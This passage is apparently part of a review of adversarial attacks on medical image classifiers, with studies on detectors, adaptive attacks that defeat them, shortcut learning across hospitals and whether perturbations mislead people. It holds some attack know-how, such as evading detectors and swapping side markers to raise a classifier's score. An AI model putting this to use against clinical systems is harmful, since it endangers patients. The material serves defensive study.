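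The patient's positioning does not affect whether a digital perturbation survives. An unexpected crop would spoil the perturbation whether the chest was centred or crooked. None of these studies compared attacks on X-rays taken under strict and loose conditions, so there is little direct evidence that taking X-rays under fixed conditions helps a digital perturbation survive.

### Adversarial training

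Adversarial training, a common way to strengthen a classifier, adds perturbed images with their correct labels to the training set. The Stable Diffusion study used it on the network from its compression test. With 75% adversarial samples, the AUROC rose from 0.496 to 0.599 under projected gradient descent and from 0.444 to 0.536 under the study's own attack. A classifier with an AUROC of 0.6 is still of little use to a hospital.

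The study doesn't report how well the classifier did on unaltered X-rays after this training. Other researchers have found that adversarial training often makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary images. Finlayson and colleagues called this an ethical problem, because more patients would be misdiagnosed in order to guard against attacks that might be rare.

In *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) compared adversarial training with detectors, which are separate models that try to recognize attacked images. They trained cancer classifiers for lung CT, mammograms (breast X-rays) and brain MRI. Projected gradient descent with a budget of only 0.004 cut accuracy on mammograms from 76.4% to 23.9%. For all three image types, the accuracies before and after the attack add up to about 100%, so the attack seems to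 have reversed almost every answer, right or wrong.

They then measured accuracy on test sets in which half the images were unaltered and half carried a similar iterated attack.

| Defence | CT | Mammograms | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6% | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| Adversarial training | 75.8% | 66.6% | 87.9% |
| Detector | 75.6% | 76.4% | 74.1% |
| Both | 77.6% | 70.4% | 80.0% |

Neither defence was best throughout, and combining them beat using either alone only on CT. The rows also measure slightly different things, because the detector removed the images it flagged, and Joel and colleagues counted a flagged image as an error only if it was unaltered. A hospital would still need someone to read the attacked images that the detector caught. Because the test sets mixed attacked and unaltered images, the figures for adversarial training also do not show how much it reduced accuracy on unaltered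 images.

### Detectors and attackers who know about them

Ma and colleagues found that attacks on medical images were easy to detect. Their detectors used values computed inside the classifier's network to separate attacked from unaltered images, with an AUROC above 0.98 for every attack tested. The researchers think this works because an attack changes the whole image, including regions far from any disease, and so produces internal values that are rare for ordinary images.

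Joel and colleagues had similar success with some detectors. At a maximum perturbation of 0.004, their best detector was 100% accurate on CT and mammograms and 90% accurate on MRI. A weaker type was only 67.1% accurate on mammograms. All the detectors did worse on smaller perturbations, although these were also less likely to change the classifier's answer.

Even a good detector can be hard to use when attacks are rare. Suppose one X-ray in 10,000 has been altered by an attack, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of unaltered images, the rate Levy and colleagues set for one of theirs. It would raise about 500 false alarms for each attack, and staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. The detector would be much more useful to an insurer that already suspects a particular clinic.

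A more basic weakness is that the attacks in these tests weren't designed to evade the detector. Levy and colleagues rebuilt five published defences for medical images and designed attacks to get around each one. They kept the perturbations within the limits that the defences' developers had used. Four of the defences were tested on chest X-rays, with the following accuracy.

| Defence | Unaltered images | Original attack | Attack adapted to the defence |
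|---|---|---|---|
| Detector that checks the network's internal values | 95.2% | 90.4% | 4% |
| Network with a built-in noise remover | 85.5% | 43.2% | 3% |
| Adversarial training combined with a detector | 79.5% | 45.4% | 19.4% |
| Extra layers meant to resist perturbations | 84.6% | 50% | 22.9% |

The first defence works much like Ma and colleagues' detectors. It had the best result against the original attack, but that fell to almost nothing when the attacker searched for perturbations that fooled the classifier and also kept its internal values looking normal. The fifth defence, which averages the answers of several networks, fell from 80.4% to 0% on CT images.

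Most of these attackers had full knowledge of the defended system, but the attack on the noise remover did not use the target's weights. Levy and colleagues instead trained several substitutes with the same kind of defence and relied on the attack transferring to the target. Accuracy still fell to 3%. They do not report results for substitutes trained on another hospital's images, which Bortsova and colleagues' results suggest would have made the attack weaker. For two of the five defences, they also had to use a different network from the original because the published version performed poorly on their data, so the original systems might have performed differently.

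## Whether ordinary variation causes the same failures

Ordinary differences between scanners, hospitals, patients and processing settings can also make a classifier fail on an X-ray that nobody has tampered with. Paschali and colleagues proposed using adversarial perturbations to test a classifier's reliability, but this works only if the classifiers that fail on perturbed images also tend to fail under ordinary variation.

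### How much X-rays vary

Hospitals control how X-rays are taken, but they use several protocols, and the sickest patients usually get a bedside X-ray from a portable machine. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports that, at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 80% of the chest X-rays with a recorded machine type came from portable machines. X-rays from intensive care also often show breathing tubes and chest drains. Such an image contains many clues to how sick the patient is, apart from the disease itself.

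X-ray images also vary between hospitals, which buy machines from different manufacturers and treat different patients. Their technologists also use different styles of marker, the metal letter that identifies the patient's left or right side. Institutions that release public research collections introduce more variation by shrinking the images and adjusting the contrast in their own ways. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, note that most collections do not document these steps or the exposure settings.

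Training favours any feature that lowers the loss, including shortcuts, which predict the label in the training images but are not signs of the disease. In ChestX-ray14, many X-rays labelled as pneumothorax show the chest drain that doctors inserted to treat it. Zech and colleagues point out that a classifier could learn to detect the drain, and would then miss emergency patients who have not been treated yet. Drains may also partly explain why Finlayson and colleagues' classifier was so accurate on unaltered X-rays.

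### Pneumonia classifiers that recognized the hospital

Zech and colleagues ran an early and influential test of whether X-ray classifiers work at hospitals they weren't trained on. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained three neural networks of the same design, one on the NIH images, one on the Mount Sinai images and one on both. None was trained on the Indiana images. The table gives each neural network's AUROC for pneumonia on patients kept out of training.

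| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network trained at a single hospital did worse at the other large hospital than at its own. Neither showed a statistically significant drop in Indiana, but only 39 of the 3,807 X-rays there showed pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real drop.

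The network trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled images, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals' images separately. The pooled score was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH ones. If a network recognizes the hospital and scores every Mount Sinai image higher, it will correctly order most pairs of patients in which only one has the label. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUROC of 0.861.

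The network scored 0.815 in Indiana, higher than any other network in the study. The fall from 0.931, which readers often take as the main result, makes it look worse than it was. Pooling the two hospitals inflated the score that a developer would have advertised, but there is no sign that it harmed performance elsewhere.

Another experiment by Zech and colleagues shows more directly that differences in disease rates can cause harm. They drew five training groups with 10,000 patients per hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, varying only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. With equal rates at both hospitals, the AUROC was 0.739 on pooled images and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it rose to 0.899 on pooled images and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The network relied more on which hospital an image came from when that was a better predictor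 of pneumonia.

A network trained to recognize which hospital an X-ray came from correctly identified all but 14 of 30,450 images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. The metal markers helped but were not necessary. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough on their own to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

Within Mount Sinai, too, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without a single error in 6,254 images. The wards used Konica Minolta machines, while the emergency department used Fujifilm ones, whose images were stored in the hospital's image archive (PACS) with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a classifier could use the make of the machine to help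 predict the diagnosis. A classifier trained only on one hospital's patients can therefore still rely on shortcuts.

Controlled capture might make it easier for a network to recognize which department an X-ray came from. Each department follows its own protocol on its own machines, which gives its images a consistent look.

### COVID-19 classifiers that relied on markers and posture

In 2020 many groups published classifiers that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays almost perfectly. They often took all their COVID-19 images from one source and all the others from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach and examined what the networks had learned.

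DeGrave and colleagues built two collections of chest X-rays. One combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays, mostly cropped from scientific publications, with all of ChestX-ray14. The other, meant to be fairer, contained 1,596 COVID-19 X-rays and 96,270 others, all from the same region of Spain. They trained networks on each collection and tested them on both. For networks trained on one collection, the AUROC fell from 0.995 on X-rays from the training sources to 0.70 on X-rays from new sources. For networks trained on the other, it fell from 0.992 to 0.76.

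Even the Spanish collection had an obvious shortcut. Of its COVID-19 images, 58.1% were anteroposterior views, compared with 4.7% of the others. A program that recognized only the view would have an AUROC of about 0.77 on this collection.

DeGrave and colleagues tested several other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks did no better, and neither did networks trained to give a single answer instead of 15. The drop also remained when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

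The researchers then edited individual X-rays. In a negative image, they replaced the side marker with one from a COVID-19 image, and the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to 50%. Only four of 1,000 random patches of the same size raised it more. Moving the shoulders of another negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in COVID-19 images, raised the probability from about 1 in 76,000 to just under 1%, though the network would still have called the image negative. The edits show that markers and posture affected the estimated probability, but not how often either one determined the network's classification.

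A side marker can cause an ordinary failure, but it can also work like an adversarial patch, and a technologist has every reason to put one in the image. Someone who knew that a classifier relied on markers could raise its score by choosing which letter to use, without calculating any gradient. Nobody appears to have tried this with a physical marker, and it would work only on a classifier with that flaw.

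DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing a classifier at a new hospital can fail to reveal a shortcut. If bedside patients are sicker at every hospital, a classifier that relies on the bedside view will do fairly well at all of them, but it will be of little use for telling which bedside patients are sicker.

### More recent tests

Those networks are six to eight years old, but newer ones have had similar problems. Rafferty and Rajan trained seven network designs on each of four public collections, three American and one Spanish, and tested every network on all four. The networks performed substantially worse on collections they had not been trained on. All the images were posteroanterior views, so the difference between standing and bedside X-rays cannot explain the drop. A separate network still identified almost perfectly which collection an image came from, which suggests that images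 carry other traces of their source even when the view is the same.

Some of that fall may be unrelated to the images. It was largest on two measures that depend on how common a disease is, and disease rates differ between the collections. The labels differ too, because programs extracted them from written reports. In one example, a radiologist wrote that there was no sign of pneumonia, and the program recorded pneumonia. When two radiologists reviewed a sample of labels from two of the collections, they disagreed with a significant number. A classifier may therefore score worse at a new hospital partly because some of the labels it is scored against are wrong.

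In a more extreme case, *JDCNet Uses Confidence Gated Privileged Modality Distillation* (2026) trained COVID-19 classifiers on X-rays from 510 patients in BIMCV, a Spanish collection, and gave some of the classifiers extra guidance from CT scans during training. On 126 X-rays from MIDRC, an American collection, half of them positive, no classifier did better than chance. Changing the threshold for a positive answer would not have helped, because the classifiers did not rank the positive cases above the negative ones. The training and test sets were both small, so the result is weak evidence about a product trained on hundreds of thousands of images.

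*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested whether differences in sharpness or contrast alone could separate positive from negative COVID-19 images. They could in COVIDx, a popular collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections assembled by medical professionals, including BIMCV and MIDRC. The failure described above therefore shows that classifiers can fail between two collections that both pass a check for these shortcuts, either because of some other shortcut or because they never learned the disease well.

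Performance can also change over time at one institution. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) describes a COVID-19 classifier trained at the University of Chicago on X-rays collected up to February 2021. Its AUROC was 0.76 on patients from the same set and 0.67 on a set that ran until January 2022. The virus, the patients and the treatments all changed in that period, so equipment may not explain the drop.

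All these studies tested research networks. A commercial classifier may have been trained on images from many more hospitals, so its performance could drop less at a new one. The studies still show that a classifier's good results at one hospital are weak evidence of how well it will work at another.

### The case that the two weaknesses are linked

The best theoretical argument for a link starts from errors under random noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, pointed out that a classifier's error rate on noisy images constrains how far away the nearest error can be. For a linear classifier the relation is exact:

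$$d = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise at each pixel, and $\mu$ is the share of noisy copies of an image that the classifier gets wrong. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The distance $d$ is the length of the smallest perturbation that causes an error, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

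Suppose noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is easy to see, causes errors on 1% of copies of a 224 × 224 image. Then $d$ is 2.33 × 0.1, or 0.23. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image's 50,176 pixels, alters each pixel by only 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level in an 8-bit image. A classifier that seems to cope well with heavy noise can still misclassify an image that has been changed this little.

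Ford and colleagues found that networks for photographs behaved much as this formula predicts. They also found that training on noisy images made networks more resistant to small perturbations, and that adversarial training made them more resistant to noise. Training on noise hardly helped in the digit experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, but the two results need not conflict. The noise in the digit experiment changed each pixel by no more than the attack did, and the formula implies that noise has to be far larger than an adversarial perturbation to be as difficult for a network.

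Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave a different reason to expect a link. They perturbed photographs so that a network misclassified them, then relabelled each photograph with the wrong class the network had chosen. The new labels looked mistaken to people, but a new network trained only on these images classified unaltered photographs far better than chance. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that predict the class, even though people don't notice them.

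X-rays may contain many faint patterns that a classifier can rely on. Zech and colleagues suspected that networks pick up subtle traces of image processing or compression. If a classifier relies on a texture that one manufacturer's software produces, that reliance can cause errors both when an attacker adds the texture and when images from a new machine lack it.

The experiments of Paschali and colleagues offer modest support. They compared three networks on skin photographs and three on brain scans, which gives six pairs within the two tasks. In five of the six, the network that lost more accuracy to random noise also lost more to adversarial perturbations. The exception was the pair of SegNet and U-Net. But the ranking also changed with the attack, so a hospital could not judge a classifier's resistance by a single figure. Inception V3 held up best against the fast gradient sign method,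 while Inception V4 was more accurate under two other attacks.

### The case against a link

Random noise and adversarial perturbations are both poor models of how X-ray images differ at a new hospital. Random changes cancelled out in the linear example, but a different processing setting makes much larger changes that follow a pattern and may not cancel out.

Suppose 60% of the weights in that example are positive and 40% negative, so that they add up to about 10. If new software makes every pixel brighter by 0.1, the score moves by 10 × 0.1, or 1.0, as much as in the calculated attack. The attack needed only a fifth of that change per pixel, but a difference of 0.1 between two manufacturers' images would not be surprising. A classifier with equal numbers of positive and negative weights would not respond to the brightening at all but would be just as easy to attack, so in this simple case,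 testing for one weakness does not show whether a classifier has the other.

The formula of Ford and colleagues also cannot, in practice, rule out small adversarial perturbations. It only lets a hospital infer from errors under noise that they exist. To show that no perturbation within 0.02 per pixel could fool the linear classifier, a hospital would have to measure an error rate below 1 in 10<sup>400</sup> under noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which nobody could do.

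Adversarial training can make some ordinary variation harder to handle. Ford and colleagues found that it made networks better at handling noise but considerably worse on photographs with fog or altered contrast. That is worrying for X-rays because contrast is one of the things manufacturers' software changes most.

The shortcuts in X-rays also tend to be large. A metal marker or a chest drain changes hundreds of pixels by far more than 0.02, so no perturbation within that limit could add or remove one. A classifier could resist every such perturbation and still rely entirely on the drain. A classifier that resists small changes has to use conspicuous features, but those features may be medically irrelevant.

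Evidence from hospitals not used in training is mixed. *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* found that adversarially trained networks for lymph node images kept high accuracy at a new hospital, but their guaranteed resistance to perturbations fell. This result suggests that differences between those hospitals' images may resemble small changes to pixels. Microscope slides differ mainly in how laboratories stain them, and there is no reason to assume that differences between portable X-rays also resemble small pixel changes.

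Training on images from several hospitals is the usual remedy for poor performance at new sites, but it did not reliably protect against attacks either. Ghamizi and colleagues compared a network trained on a mixture of collections with one trained on ChestX-ray14 alone. The mixed network did better on perturbed PadChest images and worse on perturbed CheXpert images by both of their scores. They concluded that mixing collections makes networks less robust. That conclusion is too strong, because the results differed between the two collections and there were no scores for unaltered images.

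Researchers could settle this question by attacking perhaps twenty X-ray classifiers, testing each at several unfamiliar hospitals, and checking whether the same classifiers fail both tests. None of the studies described here did that. Until someone does, a hospital has little reason to use a perturbation test in place of testing on its own patients.

### Tests for failures without an attacker

A hospital that installs a classifier should expect the manufacturer's threshold to be wrong for local patients. For the Indiana X-rays, Zech and colleagues set a threshold at which the NIH-trained network caught 38 of the 39 pneumonia cases but also flagged 82% of the X-rays without pneumonia. The network's AUROC of 0.725 doesn't show how many false alarms a particular threshold will produce. The hospital can check this by running the classifier on recent X-rays, at the manufacturer's threshold, before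 any doctor sees the results.

Such a trial needs enough diseased patients. With 39 pneumonia cases in Indiana, the 95% confidence interval for an AUROC was as wide as 0.16. If 1% of patients have the disease, a hospital would need about 10,000 consecutive X-rays to include 100 cases. The hospital could add known cases from its archive to estimate how many the classifier misses, but it should use consecutive patients to count false alarms.

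It should also calculate results separately for each department, machine and view. If a classifier does well on all patients together but poorly within each group, as the network with the pooled score of 0.931 did, it is probably using the group as a shortcut. For pneumothorax, the most revealing group is patients without a chest drain.

Editing the images can reveal shortcuts that these comparisons miss. Staff can cover or swap the side markers, as DeGrave and colleagues did, and check whether the scores change. Developers can look for problems earlier with software such as AutoQC. This free program, presented in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, summarizes a collection of images and picks out some for a person to review.

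Once developers know about a shortcut, they can sometimes train a classifier not to use it. Janizek, Erion and colleagues (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, trained a pneumonia classifier whose answers did not depend on whether the view was anteroposterior or posteroanterior. It outperformed a standard classifier on X-rays from another hospital. "Adversarial" in the title refers to the training method, not to attacks on images.

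The hospital should repeat these tests whenever it replaces a machine or updates the processing software, and also at regular intervals, because its patients will change over time. It should include a perturbation test only if someone could alter the images and gain from doing so, and that test should use attacks adapted to the classifier's defences.

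## Whether people are misled by adversarial perturbations

People who think the threat is small expect a radiologist to see the unchanged anatomy and overrule the classifier. That safeguard would fail if the perturbation misled the radiologist too. Researchers have tested perturbations on people since 2018, but mostly on untrained viewers looking at photographs of animals and everyday objects.

Some of their results seem to conflict, partly because the claim that people are as vulnerable as classifiers can mean different things. It can mean that the same images mislead both, or that changes of the same size mislead both, although each needs its own perturbation. It can also mean only that the same method of attack works on people, so that someone can calculate an image that misleads them, however large the change has to be.

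When a hospital's radiologists check the classifier's output, the most worrying images are those that mislead both the classifier and the radiologist, because one altered file would get past the check. If misleading a radiologist takes a different perturbation, the attacker has to fit two into one image, and the one meant for the radiologist may be large enough to look odd.

### Photographs shown for a fraction of a second

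An attacker who has a network's weights can calculate its gradient, but nobody can do this for a brain, because nobody knows its connections in enough detail. Researchers instead calculate perturbations on networks that stand in for human vision, then show people the perturbed images. This is a black-box transfer attack, and it gives only a lower bound on how easily people are misled, because an attack may fail just because the network was a poor stand-in.

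In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues calculated each perturbation on ten networks at once, because a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They fitted some of the networks with an input filter that blurs the picture away from its centre, as the eye does. The perturbation changed each pixel by up to 32 of 255 brightness levels, about six times the limit common in X-ray experiments (0.02 of the brightness range). Viewers could see the perturbation, but with enough time they would generally still name the right animal.

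The 38 viewers saw each photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns. They then chose between two answers, such as cat and dog. As a control, the researchers turned some perturbations upside down before adding them to the photographs. A flipped perturbation keeps its size and texture but hardly affects a network.

In the cat and dog test, 29 of 35 viewers were less accurate on perturbed photographs than on unaltered ones, and 22 were less accurate on them than on the controls. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in what appears to be the same experiment, the perturbations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the controls (95% confidence interval). The attack succeeded 57% to 89% of the time on two networks that Elsayed and colleagues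 had not used to calculate the perturbations.

To test whether perturbations cause errors only by making photographs harder to see, Elsayed and colleagues also showed viewers pictures for which both answer choices were wrong, such as an airplane perturbed towards "dog" in a session about cats and dogs. Viewers chose the answer that the perturbation favoured more than half the time, so it did more than make the picture harder to see. The bias was statistically significant only when they answered quickly.

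Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test with about 50 people and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with the perturbations and 8.9% with the controls. They note that such large perturbations may cover parts of the picture that people need, so this small difference does not show that anyone saw a cat as a dog.

### Guessing what the machine answered

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reports eight experiments, most with 200 people recruited online. Participants could take as long as they liked, and usually had to guess which label a network had given to an image. Many of the images were abstract patterns that a network had confidently labelled as objects, such as an orange-yellow blob labelled "bagel". When people chose between the network's label and a random one, 98% of them picked the network's label more often than chance.

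That figure counts everyone who did better than chance, however slightly. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate how often people and the network agreed on average.

| Images | Number of labels or images to choose from | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, random alternative | 2 | 74% | 50% |
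| Abstract patterns, network's second choice as alternative | 2 | 62% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, guessing the network's label | 48 | 10% | 2% |
| Patterns like television static | 8 | 29% | 12.5% |
| Perturbed handwritten digits | 9 | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch in one corner | 2 | 73% | 50% |
| Objects with altered surfaces | 2 | 60% | 50% |

The difference is greatest in the test with 48 labels. Zhou and Firestone reported that 88% of people agreed with the network at above-chance rates, but a person needed only two matches in 48 images to be counted, and half of the people with one match were counted too. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of blindfolded people would have been counted by this method. In the two experiments with 48 labels, none of the 335 people agreed with the network on even half of the images.

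Dujmović and colleagues then ran their own test with ten of the abstract patterns and four labels for each. When the three wrong labels were chosen at random, people chose the network's label 50% of the time. When the wrong labels fit an obvious feature of the pattern, such as a glowing orange curve that could suggest a volcano, a lighter or a table lamp, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. People seem to have used colour and rough shape to eliminate unlikely labels.

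These experiments provide little evidence about perturbed X-rays. People did only slightly better than chance on the perturbed digits, the nearest equivalent, even though the attack had changed up to 14% of the pixels. Zhou and Firestone did not test faint perturbations spread over a whole photograph and doubted that people could decipher them.

An image can look like something without appearing to be that thing. For example, a cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. An experiment that forces people to choose a label cannot separate the two, and neither can a classifier that has to pick the best label from a list. A radiologist, however, can describe a shadow as vague and ask for another scan.

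### Smaller perturbations and no time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues also tested perturbations of the sizes that attackers use against networks. In three experiments with almost 400 people each, they showed participants two altered copies of the same photograph side by side and let them look for as long as they wanted. The perturbations changed pixels by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness levels. This range includes the limit of 0.02 used in the X-ray experiments, which is about 5 levels.

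In one experiment, people saw two copies of the same image, such as an omelette, with one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". The researchers asked which copy looked more like a cat in some trials and more like a truck in others. Neither copy looked like either, but people chose the "cat" copy more often when asked about cats than when asked about trucks, as the networks predicted. A general difference in sharpness or quality between the copies could not explain that.

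The bias was small. With a change of 2 levels, people chose the predicted copy 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that had no part in calculating the perturbation. In each of the three experiments, the average bias over all four sizes was between 3 and 7 percentage points above chance. It grew with the size of the perturbation and appeared for every type of object tested.

So the same faint perturbations push people and networks in the same direction. But when Veerabadran and colleagues showed people one perturbed photograph at a time and asked what it was, they made few mistakes, even at 16 levels. A network given the same kind of image often changes its answer. The influence seen in the pairs is too weak to overcome the real content of the photograph.

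### Perturbations from adversarially trained networks

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) had a much larger effect on people by using a different stand-in model. They calculated some perturbations on a standard ResNet-50 and others on adversarially trained versions of it. Viewers recruited online saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine animal categories.

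The researchers limited the perturbation's overall length, the measure used in Ford and colleagues' formula, instead of the change to each pixel. Their largest main budget was 30, for a colour picture with 150,528 values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly, that would change each value by

$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.077,$$

or about 20 brightness levels, though the attack could change some parts of the picture much more than others. A perturbation that uses the full 0.02 at every pixel has a length of about 7.8, roughly a quarter as much. Two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart.

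Perturbations of length 30 from the best adversarially trained network changed about 90% of people's answers from the original category to another. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same length from the standard network had very little effect. The results were nearly the same whether people saw the picture for 100 or 800 milliseconds.

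How people compare with networks depends on the network. Perturbations had to be about twice as large to have the same effect on people as on a second adversarially trained network. A standard network gave wrong answers after changes far too small to affect people's answers. A hospital classifier without adversarial training is therefore likely to be much easier to mislead than its users.

### Why adversarial training makes the difference

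A linear classifier shows why adversarial training could bring a network's perturbations closer to what people notice. Suppose that diseased images are brighter than healthy ones by an average of $d$ at one pixel, and that the classifier gives this pixel a positive weight $w$. The pixel then adds $wd$ to the gap between the average scores of the two groups. An attacker can darken it by $\varepsilon$ in diseased images and brighten it by $\varepsilon$ in healthy ones, which reduces its contribution to

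$$w(d - 2\varepsilon).$$

With a budget of 0.02, a pixel that differs by less than 0.04 between the groups now narrows the gap instead of widening it. Adversarial training therefore pushes the classifier to ignore faint differences and rely on larger ones, which people are more likely to see. The gradient of a linear classifier's score is its list of weights, so any perturbation calculated from the gradient will strengthen or weaken those larger differences.

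Real networks are more complicated, but the perturbations that Gaziv and colleagues made are consistent with this explanation. Perturbations from a lightly trained version of the network affected people less. But more training did not always help. The version trained against the largest perturbations also needed bigger changes to mislead people.

A perturbation that adds visible features may not mislead anyone. If a change makes a dog look like a frog to most people, "frog" may be a fair description of the new picture. Elsayed and colleagues could say they had fooled their viewers because people with more time generally gave the original answer. Gaziv and colleagues showed images for at most 800 milliseconds, so their results don't establish what people would say after a long look. An X-ray altered in this way might show a convincing nodule, which would make it closer to a falsified image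 than to an adversarially perturbed one.

### Single neurons and shared categories

In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) came closer to attacking a brain directly. They used implanted electrodes to record from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the brain's system for recognizing objects. Each day they calculated perturbations using a network that predicted the sites' responses, showed the monkey each perturbed image for 100 milliseconds, and used the recordings to improve the network. The perturbations became steadily more effective over six days.

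The researchers compared the largest change they could cause in each site's response with how much that response normally varied between photographs. By this measure, the monkey's neurons were about a tenth as sensitive as units in a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. The neurons could be more sensitive than this, because the researchers' model of them was imperfect.

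A perturbation of length 10, a third of the largest main budget in the human experiment, made the neurons fire faster for pictures from their least preferred category than they normally did for pictures from their favourite. Yet the altered pictures usually did not look like the favourite category. The experiment measured neurons but did not test what the monkey recognised in the pictures. Recognition depends on many neurons together, so a large change at one site may not change what the animal sees.

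Later research supports the importance of adversarial training. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) cite recordings from 2026 in which researchers could control neurons more strongly with adversarially trained networks than with standard ones. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) reports a similar contrast in models fitted to human brain scans, though how real brains respond to those perturbations is unknown.

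Reznik and colleagues' own experiment suggests that these networks are still imperfect stand-ins for people. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two adversarially trained networks confidently disagreed. For example, one network labelled a picture a lion and the other labelled it a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit. The networks' labels matched people's answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority answer of the other participants matched about 86% of the time.

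The networks' scores understate how well they predict people's choices. The two networks used to make each picture gave it different labels, so whichever label a person chose matched one network and not the other, and the average score had to be close to 50%. A fairer test used 17 other adversarially trained networks that had played no part in making the pictures. Their labels matched people's 67.3% of the time, while one person's labels matched another's 81.3% of the time. An attacker who used one of these networks to predict what people would see would do better than chance but often be wrong.

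### Medical images and clinicians

The experiments described so far used images of familiar things. Medical images are less familiar to most people, and the one large set of experiments that used them tried to help viewers rather than mislead them. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) used adversarially trained networks to calculate perturbations that strengthened the correct answer, so that beginners could see more clearly what distinguishes one category from another.

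Beginners practiced recognizing four species of moth, several kinds of skin lesion, and benign or precancerous colon tissue under the microscope. They started with easy, strongly enhanced images and moved on to harder, less enhanced ones. In the moth pictures, the perturbation visibly enlarged the wing spots that mark one species. A control group saw randomly chosen, unaltered images.

On a final test with unaltered images, the beginners who had received help scored 33% to 72% further above chance than the control group. In a test with four categories, for example, chance is 25%, so scoring 55% instead of 45% would be a 50% gain. The beginners who received help also finished the training 20% to 23% faster. These figures combine the effects of choosing easier images and enhancing them, so they do not show how much the perturbations contributed.

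The study suggests that networks can find features in medical images that also matter to people. Someone might use the same calculation to weaken those features or strengthen misleading ones. But Talbot and colleagues did not try this, and they did not use X-rays. People new to a category may also be easier to influence than specialists.

In *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021) tested a pathologist on microscope images of breast tissue. They chose 20 images with tumour cells that a ResNet-18 had classified correctly, and perturbed each one so that the network missed the tumour. The pathologist, who did not know the correct labels, looked at two sets. In the first, the pathologist found tumour cells in 17 of the 20 original images and 18 of the 20 perturbed ones. In the second, the pathologist found them in 18 of the originals and 18 of the perturbed images.

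The perturbations that fooled the network every time therefore did not make this pathologist less accurate. But a test with one pathologist and 20 images was too small to reveal a small bias like the one Veerabadran and colleagues found. Foote and colleagues also used a standard network, and perturbations made to fool such networks tend to affect people least. All the images contained tumours, so the test could not show whether a perturbation can make a specialist see a tumour in healthy tissue.

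In the closest test on chest X-rays, the Stable Diffusion study, a clinician's readings sometimes changed, but the attack was designed only to fool the classifier and may have altered the anatomy itself. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (2020) tested radiologists on blurred mammograms, and *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN* (2018) tested them on falsified ones. No published experiment appears to have tested radiologists on X-rays with small perturbations designed to mislead them.

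### What might carry over to a radiologist

Radiologists work under different conditions from the viewers in these experiments. Even a quick reading takes many times longer than 63 milliseconds, and perturbations from standard networks had their largest effects when images were shown very briefly. Elsayed and colleagues also fixed viewers' distance from the screen, asked them to look at its centre, and based their blurring filter on that arrangement. Radiologists look around the image, zoom in and adjust the contrast. Zooming in may reveal that a suspicious texture has no anatomical shape, but raising the contrast would also strengthen the perturbation.

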